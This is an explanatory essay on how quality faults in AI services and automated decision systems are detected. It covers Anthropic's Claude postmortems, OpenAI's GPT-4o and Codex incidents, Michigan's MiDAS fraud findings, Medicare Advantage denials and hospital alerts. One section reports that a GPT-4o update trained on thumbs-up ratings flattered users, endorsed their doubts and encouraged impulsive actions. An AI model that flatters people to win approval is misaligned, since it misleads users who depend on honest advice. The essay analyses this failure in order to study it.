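A large AI service runs copies of a model on many servers and several kinds of chip. Software decides which server handles each request, and other software picks each token (a word or part of a word) from the probabilities the model calculates. A fault in either can make the answers worse even when the model has not changed.

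According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs on 5 August 2025. Users started reporting worse answers early that month, but Anthropic struggled to tell these reports from normal variation in feedback.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 5% of the ordinary answers they rate and 15% of the misrouted ones. If a share s of requests goes to the wrong servers, then

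$$\text{thumbs-down rate} = 0.15\,s + 0.05\,(1-s) = 0.05 + 0.10\,s$$

When s is 0.8%, the rate is 5.08%. If the rate moves by half a point from week to week as different people bring different tasks, nobody will notice. When s is 16%, the rate is 6.6%, and somebody will probably notice the change.

The routing was also "sticky", so once a person's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up requests were likely to go there too. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of misrouting, about a third of the people who sent 50 requests would get at least one bad answer. Sticky routing concentrates the same number of bad answers on fewer people. One developer could therefore complain of constant failures while a colleague saw none.

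Two more faults appeared before Anthropic had found the first. On 25 August it misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. On 26 August it deployed new code for choosing tokens, which exposed an old bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable token. Engineers had removed a workaround that had hidden the bug since December 2024, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

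Then, on 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the incident. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to it because the change looked ordinary.

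The diagnosis came in stages. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a status notice attributing 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1, between 25 and 28 August, to a software rollout. Those dates match the server misconfiguration, which continued to corrupt some Sonnet 4 answers until 2 September. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported two resolved bugs on 9 September and added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September, and the full explanation followed on 17 September.

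Anthropic's usual tests did not detect these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If Claude made an error and then fixed it, it would still get full marks on a test that scores only the finished program, even though the user would have seen the error and waited for the fix. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers could see that complaints had risen but might not be able to read the conversations they needed to reproduce the fault.

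### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* also traces the next spring's complaints to three overlapping causes, this time in the software around the model.

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. On 4 March 2026 it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program look frozen. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

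The second was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. An update on 26 March was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

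On 16 April the company added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool uses, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

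The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments made this harder, and one of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the deletion bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the bug's cause.

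In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026), a developer, had 11 idle sessions open and estimated that he did more prompting in such sessions than in new ones, although Anthropic called them a corner case. A test suite made up of fresh sessions would have missed much of how heavy users work.

### When a memory fault looks like a billing fault

The deletion bug also led to complaints about usage limits. AI services cache input they have already processed so that the next request can reuse it, but this works only if the earlier part of the conversation is unchanged. The bug kept changing it by deleting reasoning, so Claude Code had to process the conversation again, which used up more of the user's allowance. Anthropic believes this is why people reported that their allowances were running out too fast. Someone whose five-hour allowance ran out in 90 minutes would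 naturally suspect that their usage was being measured incorrectly.

The bug cannot explain all of those complaints, because they began on 23 March, three days before it existed, according to MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* (2026). Several other changes happened in the same weeks, including a change to the cache (VentureBeat, 2026) and a temporary promotion (Anthropic, 2026).

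| Date in March 2026 | Change | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | Cache expires sooner for some requests | Some Claude Code users |
| 13th | Off-peak allowance doubles | Free, Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 26th | Anthropic announces that allowances will run down faster at weekday peak hours | Free, Pro and Max plans |
| 26th | Bug starts deleting reasoning | People returning to idle sessions |
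| 28th | Doubled off-peak allowance ends | Free, Pro, Max and Team plans |

Only the cache change could have raised anyone's consumption before the 23rd. It may not have done so, since Anthropic staff disputed a user's claim that it had made the service more expensive overall.

Anthropic's first explanation was plausible but incomplete. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps* reports that the company blamed peak-hour limits and very long conversations. Anthropic said it had fixed some bugs, but that none had caused incorrect billing. It expected the peak-hour change to make about 7% of users hit limits they would not have hit before. The complaints were not linked to the deleted reasoning until the later postmortem.

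Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, also complained that their limits drained quickly. OpenAI traced some of these complaints to yet another cause, fraud-prevention systems that were wrongly restricting accounts. Counting such complaints would not show which fault was behind them, as with the lender's overcharged customers and refused movers.

### What users measured, and how Anthropic responded

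On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing nearly 235,000 tool uses. She found that Claude had shifted from reading files before changing them to editing straight away, and that users had to step in more often. Her count of user corrections is the closest thing to an override record in these incidents, and it correctly indicated a problem weeks before the company published its full explanation.

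Laurenzo's complaint was less reliable about the cause. She reported that Claude's reasoning had become shallower from February, before any of the three changes in the postmortem. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that a display change had removed reasoning from the saved transcripts, so her files could understate how much Claude was thinking. He added that the model had been setting its own thinking time since 9 February. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concluded that the symptoms she described closely fit the three causes, though the postmortem does not confirm every claim.

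A widely shared benchmark result was weaker evidence. It showed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 falling from 83.3% to 68.3%, but VentureBeat reported an outside researcher's objection that the first run had used six tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks included in both runs, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another possibility, habituation, in which people get used to a tool that once seemed magical and begin to notice its flaws. Complaints would then rise even though the model hadn't changed. Rerunning the same tasks often enough to average out chance would help distinguish habituation from a real decline.

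Users were angry at Anthropic's response as well as the faults. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame. Some said they felt "gaslit", and several cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the eventual explanation but said that "a month to get this out is crummy".

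Anthropic rejected the charge that it lacked transparency and said it had documented the causes in full. It had a fair point about the lower reasoning effort, which it had announced in its public change log and in a pop-up. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, found many users complaining that the company had not highlighted the change. One commenter who replied to Cherny learned of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day's work. People who use a tool every day can easily click past a notice, as doctors do with alerts.

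Anthropic credited those who used its feedback command, or posted specific, reproducible examples online, as "the ones who ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". An engineer has nothing to try when a user says only that "Claude feels worse", but if the user reports that Claude forgot why it had changed a file just after the user came back from lunch, the engineer can leave a session idle for an hour and see what happens.

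Some users may never see the bad output. InfoQ quotes a commenter who said that people working interactively can notice a drop in quality and correct course, but in automated pipelines the drop goes unnoticed until several tasks later. If quality fell in both settings, complaints could come only from the interactive users.

### A flattering update that users liked

OpenAI had the opposite problem with GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. User feedback looked good before the launch and bad afterwards. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model sycophantic: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

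OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The model did well on standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares their responses with everyone else's. The group seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision.

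An approval rate can rise while answers get worse because people rate how an answer feels at the time. Suppose 100 people ask a model about their business plans, 30 of the plans have a serious flaw, and people give a thumbs-up to praise 90% of the time and to criticism 50% of the time.

| | Old version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans criticised | 20 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Plans praised | 80 | 95 |
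| Correct verdicts | 90 | 75 |
| Expected thumbs-up | 82 | 88 |

The approval rate rises by six points as the number of correct verdicts falls by 15. Someone with a flawed plan may not discover the flaw for months, so their rating comes well before they can tell praise from good advice. OpenAI said in its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

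OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The A/B test also counted these ratings, so it could not serve as an independent check on whether they had pushed the training in a bad direction.

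Acceptance records have the same weakness wherever reviewers like the model's mistakes, as the loan officer with a sales target may like wrong approvals.

### How long each stage took

The companies do not give a separate date for the first complaint about every fault, because users were describing symptoms that several faults shared.

| Fault | Start | First reports | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
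| GPT-4o flattery | 24–25 April 2025 | Within days | Problem clear by 27 April; causes still tentative on 2 May | 27–29 April |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Early August | By 4 September | 4 September; other platforms later |
| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | Not separately dated | By 2 September | 28 August for Opus 4.1; 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Claude: compiler bug | 26 August 2025 | Not separately dated | By 4 September for one model | 4–12 September |
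| Claude Code: lower effort | 4 March 2026 | Soon after | Known change, but judged a mistake only later | 7 April |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Mixed with earlier complaints | By 10 April, after more than a week's search | 10 April |
| Claude Code: brevity instruction | 16 April 2026 | Not separately dated | By 20 April | 20 April |

The two longest delays had different causes. Misrouted requests went on for 30 days because the fault was small at first and hard to see. The lower reasoning effort lasted 34 days. Anthropic knew what it had changed and users complained almost at once, but the company still thought the trade-off was right, so better detection would have done little to shorten that delay.

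OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's flattery within days by restoring an earlier version. It had a single prominent update to suspect, so it did not need to know which part of that update had caused the problem. Anthropic did not have this option in August 2025, when the possible causes included routine changes that nobody had thought of as updates to the model.

### Linking complaints to changes

To help with diagnosis, a change log must record what changed, when, and which models, software versions, servers and users each change reached. It must also include changes that nobody expects to affect quality. A log of model updates alone would have left out the load-balancing change of 29 August. The feedback tool can then attach the model, software version, server and user to each complaint, so investigators can compare people who had a change with people who did not.

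Splitting the ratings by route would have made the first fault much easier to see. In the invented example, misrouting 0.8% of requests raised the overall thumbs-down rate from 5% to only 5.08%, but the rate among misrouted requests was 15%. A hundred ratings from misrouted requests would include about 15 thumbs-downs instead of five, a difference of more than four standard deviations. The service would need about 12,500 ratings in all to collect that hundred.

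Dates alone could not have separated the two changes of 26 March 2026, when Anthropic announced the peak-hour limits and also introduced the deletion bug. Their scope could have:

| | Session never idle for an hour | Session idle for over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday peak hours | Faster limits | Faster limits and deleted reasoning |
| Other times | Neither | Deleted reasoning |

If unusual consumption was concentrated in the right-hand column, the bug would be the more likely cause; if it was concentrated in the top row, the limits would be. The end of the promotion two days later would make the bottom row harder to interpret for many subscribers. Enterprise customers had neither the promotion nor the new peak-hour limits, so a jump in their consumption after idle sessions would have pointed much more clearly to the bug.

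*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation of this kind that OpenAI tried in October 2025, after users complained that Codex had got worse. OpenAI had seen no immediate sign of trouble in its own use of the tool or in its main product statistics. The team rebuilt the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. All employees switched to the same setup as customers. The team also removed over 60 feature flags, which turn a change on for some users and not others, and began removing 80 more.

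OpenAI then tested each type of hardware and every version of the program since 0.40, and checked whether hardware or version was linked to how many users stayed from hour to hour. It found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI retired it. A bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages mid-answer. Anthropic's users had seen foreign characters two months earlier for an unrelated reason, so even a very specific symptom may not identify its cause.

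The Codex team also found a problem that a change log could only partly reveal. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a summary and carries on. Each summary made the model less accurate, and a growing share of sessions included at least one. A log can show when a company introduced a feature, but people may take months to start relying on it.

A long log also produces false leads. If OpenAI had checked each of those 140 or so flags for a link with complaints, using the common 5% significance threshold, about seven would have appeared linked by chance. Investigators have to test a suspected change directly by reversing it for some users, or by running the same tasks with and without it, as Anthropic did with its brevity instruction. They may also need to test combinations of changes, because the changes to GPT-4o had looked harmless individually.

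Public logs are often too vague to link a complaint to a particular change. OpenAI admitted that its release notes had said too little about the GPT-4o update. Anthropic's public log for 7 April 2026 listed the return to high effort only for certain groups, including Team and Enterprise customers, according to VentureBeat, while the postmortem describes a general reversal on that date. An outside analyst reading a Pro subscriber's complaint from 8 April could not tell which effort setting the subscriber had been using.

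## Complaints, appeals and surveys: how faults come to light

A user of Claude Code can complain minutes after a bad answer. To appeal, people who lose unemployment benefits, or whose insurer refuses to pay for a scan, must understand the decision, find the right form and meet a deadline, and most never do. Two American appeal records show how much these missing appeals matter, because officials later checked decisions that nobody had appealed: fraud findings against unemployed people in Michigan, and refusals of care by private Medicare insurers.

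Michigan's system made mistakes from its launch, and the insurers' wrong refusals came from company policy, staff and software alike, so neither case is a record of drift. The records show how many wrong decisions are appealed at all, which limits what appeals could reveal about a model that had drifted.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In late 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could accuse people of benefit fraud without human involvement. It demanded repayment plus penalties of up to four times the original amount, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, according to the University of Michigan (2024), and they waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

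The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015. The case counts below come from its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the 92% figure comes from an earlier state audit that FOX 17 described.

| Fraud findings | Cases | Share that did not stand |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved through appeals | 4,955 | About 92% |
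| Not appealed, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Not appealed, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Only about 7% of these cases went through an appeal. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that the agency reversed about 44,000 of the rest, or 70%. Even if every appealed finding was wrong, appeals included only about a tenth of the wrong findings. "Wrong" here means that the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud. The agency said most of the people it cleared had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat.

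The investigators' cases also show how much human review can miss. Even after an investigator became involved, the agency issued about 9,900 fraud findings that it later reversed. These figures do not show what share of errors the investigators caught, because they leave out people the investigators cleared at the time.

Some people did not appeal because they did not know in time that they could. State auditors concluded in April 2016 that the agency had failed to give proper notice to people accused in 2014, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Others got a confusing number of letters. A professor told Michigan Public (2015) that the system could send one person five or six notices of ineligibility, then a separate fraud notice for each. Appealing also took effort. An advocate told FOX 17 that people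 took time off work to attend hearings in person and learned when they arrived that the judge had dismissed the case.

The appeals that did arrive were hard to interpret. The queue of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, about 18 months after the launch. Most were probably not about fraud, since only 4,955 fraud cases from the whole period went through appeals. Judges sided with the agency in only 8% of fraud cases, but they sided with it in only 21% of other disputes too, so a manager could easily have blamed the fraud losses on a general problem with appeals instead of a fault in the fraud software.

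In August 2015, 22 months into the period it later reviewed, the agency stopped using the computer alone to decide fraud cases. Two professors had already sent the US Department of Labor a report on the pattern they were seeing.

An important cause became public much later, in May 2017, when the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave reasons for 6,872 reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had originally averaged a person's quarterly wages. For example, if someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight, averaging assigns them $500 in each of the 13 weeks. They then seem to have hidden earnings while claiming.

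A judge who clears an accused person corrects one case, but the pattern is much easier to see when someone reviews thousands of cases and records a reason for each. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes another cause, found through a newspaper's freedom of information request. It reports that the records pointed to a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without having all the information it needed. The 93% in the headline comes from a first, partial review, which covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017).

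### Why most appeals can succeed when most denials are right

Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people, require advance approval for many treatments. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they appealed.

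Far fewer than four in five denials appear to be wrong. Federal inspectors checked a random sample of denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) reports their estimate that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a plausible range of 9% to 19%. Within three months, the insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these wrong denials.

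KFF's figures for 2019 make it possible to fit the two results together. That year, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials, and just over 80% of the appeals succeeded. Combining these rates with the inspectors' estimates gives a rough picture of 1,000 denials:

| | Appealed and overturned | Appealed and upheld | Not appealed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 28 | 0 | 105 | 133 |
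| Correct denials | 32 | 15 | 820 | 867 |
| Total | 60 | 15 | 925 | 1,000 |

The table assumes that all the reversals of wrong denials followed appeals, as most did, and that no later appeals succeeded. It also treats the 15 insurers as typical. The 28 could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 57, so the split between wrong and correct denials in the first column is uncertain. Even so, the share of appeals that succeed (80%) is clearly much higher than the share of denials that are wrong (13%).

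Part of the gap arises because people appeal wrong denials more often than correct ones. If w is the share of denials that are wrong, and people appeal a share a_w of the wrong ones and a_c of the correct ones, then

$$\text{share of appealed denials that are wrong} = \frac{w\,a_w}{w\,a_w + (1-w)\,a_c}$$

In the table, a_w is about 21% and a_c about 5.4%, which gives 37%. The rest of the gap comes from the 32 correct denials that the insurers overturned. KFF notes that some requests may lack paperwork that the doctor later supplies with the appeal. In such cases, both the denial and its reversal could have been reasonable.

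The size of the gap varies, so a manager cannot correct for it by a standard amount. Applying Michigan's 92% to the fraud findings that nobody appealed would overstate the number of wrong findings by about a third, while applying the insurers' 80% to all their denials would overstate the number of wrong denials sixfold. Michigan's 92% also includes cases that judges dismissed, modified or sent back to the agency, so it is not quite an error rate.

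The reversal rate would also be a poor sign of drift. If the wrong denials in the table doubled to 266 and everyone kept the same appeal habits, the reversal rate would rise only from 80% to 87%, and the number of appeals would rise from 75 to 96. Either increase could also happen if doctors became slower to send their paperwork.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a reversal rate of 67% for 2025, but it covers only six large insurers and non-urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% does not show that decisions improved. The rules of appeal also matter. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Federal inspectors have suggested that this makes insurers look more closely at the first appeal. Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and the public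 insurance marketplace have no such automatic review, and their reversal rates were 47% and 43%.

### Who complains

In 2024, people appealed 1.6% of denials by Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% of those by CVS. At these rates, CVS would get about 12 times as many appeals as Kaiser for the same number of denials, even if the two companies' decisions were equally good.

Differences between services can be just as misleading. In the government-run part of Medicare, patients and providers appealed 19.6% of ambulance denials in 2022 but 1.5% of denials for equipment such as powered wheelchairs. Yet 64% of the equipment appeals succeeded, compared with 26% of the ambulance appeals. An investigator would start with ambulances if guided by the appeal rate and with equipment if guided by the success rate, but these figures don't show which service had more wrong denials.

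Time and knowledge probably explain some of the variation. The federal inspectors also examined refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, which doctors and hospitals can dispute. Insurers reversed about 35% of the wrong payment refusals within three months, compared with 21% of the wrong refusals made before care was given. A hospital has staff who know the billing rules, while a patient may be ill and seeing the rules for the first time. However, the samples were small, so the difference could be due to chance.

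If a fault mainly affects people who seldom complain, the complaints can suggest that it mainly affects a different group. Suppose a faulty update makes the lender's model wrongly refuse 200 first-time borrowers and 50 business owners. If 1% of the first-time borrowers and 10% of the business owners complain, the lender gets two complaints from first-time borrowers and five from business owners.

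Those who do appeal may wait for weeks. One insurer in the inspectors' sample refused a scan for an 81-year-old with cancer of the womb lining, and the doctor needed five weeks to get the refusal reversed. The original request contained enough evidence to approve the scan.

### How a ticket loses the cause

Staff who handle complaints have to choose a category quickly, and they usually choose one that describes what the customer experienced. Two cases from the inspectors' sample would probably have gone into the same category. In both, an insurer refused to pay for radiation treatment because it found no prior authorization, and the provider sent a screenshot proving there was one. In the first case, an employee had overlooked the authorization in the file. In the second, the insurer's software had misread the dates the authorization covered.

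The insurer in the second case recorded the cause, paid the $668 claim and corrected its system. If the ticket had said only "no authorization on file; reversed and paid", the provider would still have been paid, but the software could have gone on refusing other valid claims. The screenshot helped by ruling out the obvious explanation, that nobody had asked for approval.

Another claim shows how a plausible category can hide a fault. An insurer refused to pay $108 for physical therapy because the provider appeared to be outside its network. The provider was in the network but had several taxpayer numbers, and the software had picked the wrong one. Staff were supposed to choose the number by hand in such cases, but because of a programming error, the software never sent them the claim. A ticket marked "out of network" would have looked like a routine coverage dispute. The insurer discovered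 the error only when the inspectors asked for the file, and then found 163 other payment requests that the error might have affected.

As with Anthropic's overlapping faults, it is easier to find everyone affected if each ticket also records the decision date and the software or model version. Closing each case separately makes this harder, because the person who reverses one decision may never see the next complaint about the same fault.

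Organisations remove more detail when they total their cases for a regulator. Medicare Advantage insurers report appeals as totals for each contract, with no breakdown by type of service. The federal agency that runs Medicare is testing more detailed reports in 2026 and expects to require them from all plans in 2027. The separate figures that insurers must now publish on their websites give only percentages. An insurer that reports 0% of denials overturned does not have to say whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

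Researchers have the same problem. Wright and colleagues collected faults in hospital alerts and had to discard nine of their 82 cases because nobody could supply enough detail to classify them.

### How hospitals discover faulty alerts

Alongside the four Brigham faults, Wright and colleagues published a survey asking 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical computing, how their sites had discovered malfunctions. User reports had revealed faults at 83% of the sites, and reviews of performance reports had done so at 21%. The later collection of 68 faults counts each fault once, by how it was discovered.

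| How people found the fault | Sites in the 2016 survey (of 29) | Faults in the 2018 collection (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from users | 24 | 37 |
| The officer's own use, or a demonstration | 14 | 1 |
| Testing | 9 | 5 |
| Performance reports or firing logs | 6 | 17 |
| Clinicians' reasons for overriding | Not listed | 5 |
| Changes in the data an alert used | Not listed | 2 |
| Investigation of another fault | Not listed | 1 |

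The two columns measure different things. The survey allowed several methods per site, so the 83% is the share of sites where users had revealed at least one fault, not the share of faults that users found. The 29 officers had answered an email to a professional mailing list, and the researchers did not consider them representative. The researchers went looking for some of the 17 faults found in logs.

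Both sources also leave out faults that nobody has found. Since users seldom report missing alerts, they probably reveal a smaller share of faults than either column suggests. Few of the officers trusted their own safeguards to catch every malfunction before it reached users. Eighteen had little or no confidence in this, and none had complete confidence.

User reports are still necessary because some faults don't show up in a chart of how often an alert fires. In 14 of the 68 cases, the alert appeared for the right patients but showed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action. In another three, it appeared correctly but slowed the whole records system.

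Monitoring the input data can reveal faults that users are unlikely to report. One hospital's alert reminded doctors to check blood levels of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine. When a new brand arrived, nobody added it to the alert's list, so doctors who prescribed it got no reminder. An analyst noticed a sudden drop in prescriptions for an older brand, saw that doctors had switched to the new one, and found that the alert didn't cover it.

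Staff may also correct an error without reporting a fault in the system, as some of Allegheny County's call workers did. Interviewees in *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, a study of 25 people at an Australian health district, said that nurses' checks before giving medicines and pharmacists' medication reviews were ways to catch errors caused by the records system.

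Doctors are also more likely to report some kinds of problem than others. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians about electronic medical records, compared formal reports, made to an incident system or the IT department, with informal ones made to colleagues or supervisors. About 70% of incidents involving system reliability were reported formally, but only 30% of those involving usability were. A model that slowly gets worse may seem more like a usability problem than an outage, so formal reports could easily miss it. Some physicians said they had reported safety problems and received no response.

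### Whether hospitals watch their models now

Many hospitals with predictive AI check it after deployment, but often not continuously. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals did some monitoring after implementation in 2024, most of them without continuous drift detection. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 US hospitals that used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Well-resourced health systems did these checks more often than rural hospitals and those serving the poorest areas, so the hospitals that check least may also have the fewest staff to investigate complaints.

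*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, lists override rates and users' response times among the measures hospitals should monitor, along with accuracy, missing data and safety events. It is harder to establish how many hospitals follow this advice. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* used a survey that asked what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI had been evaluated locally for accuracy, for bias and through "postimplementation monitoring". A hospital that reviews its models once a year could give the same answer about monitoring as one that charts overrides every day.
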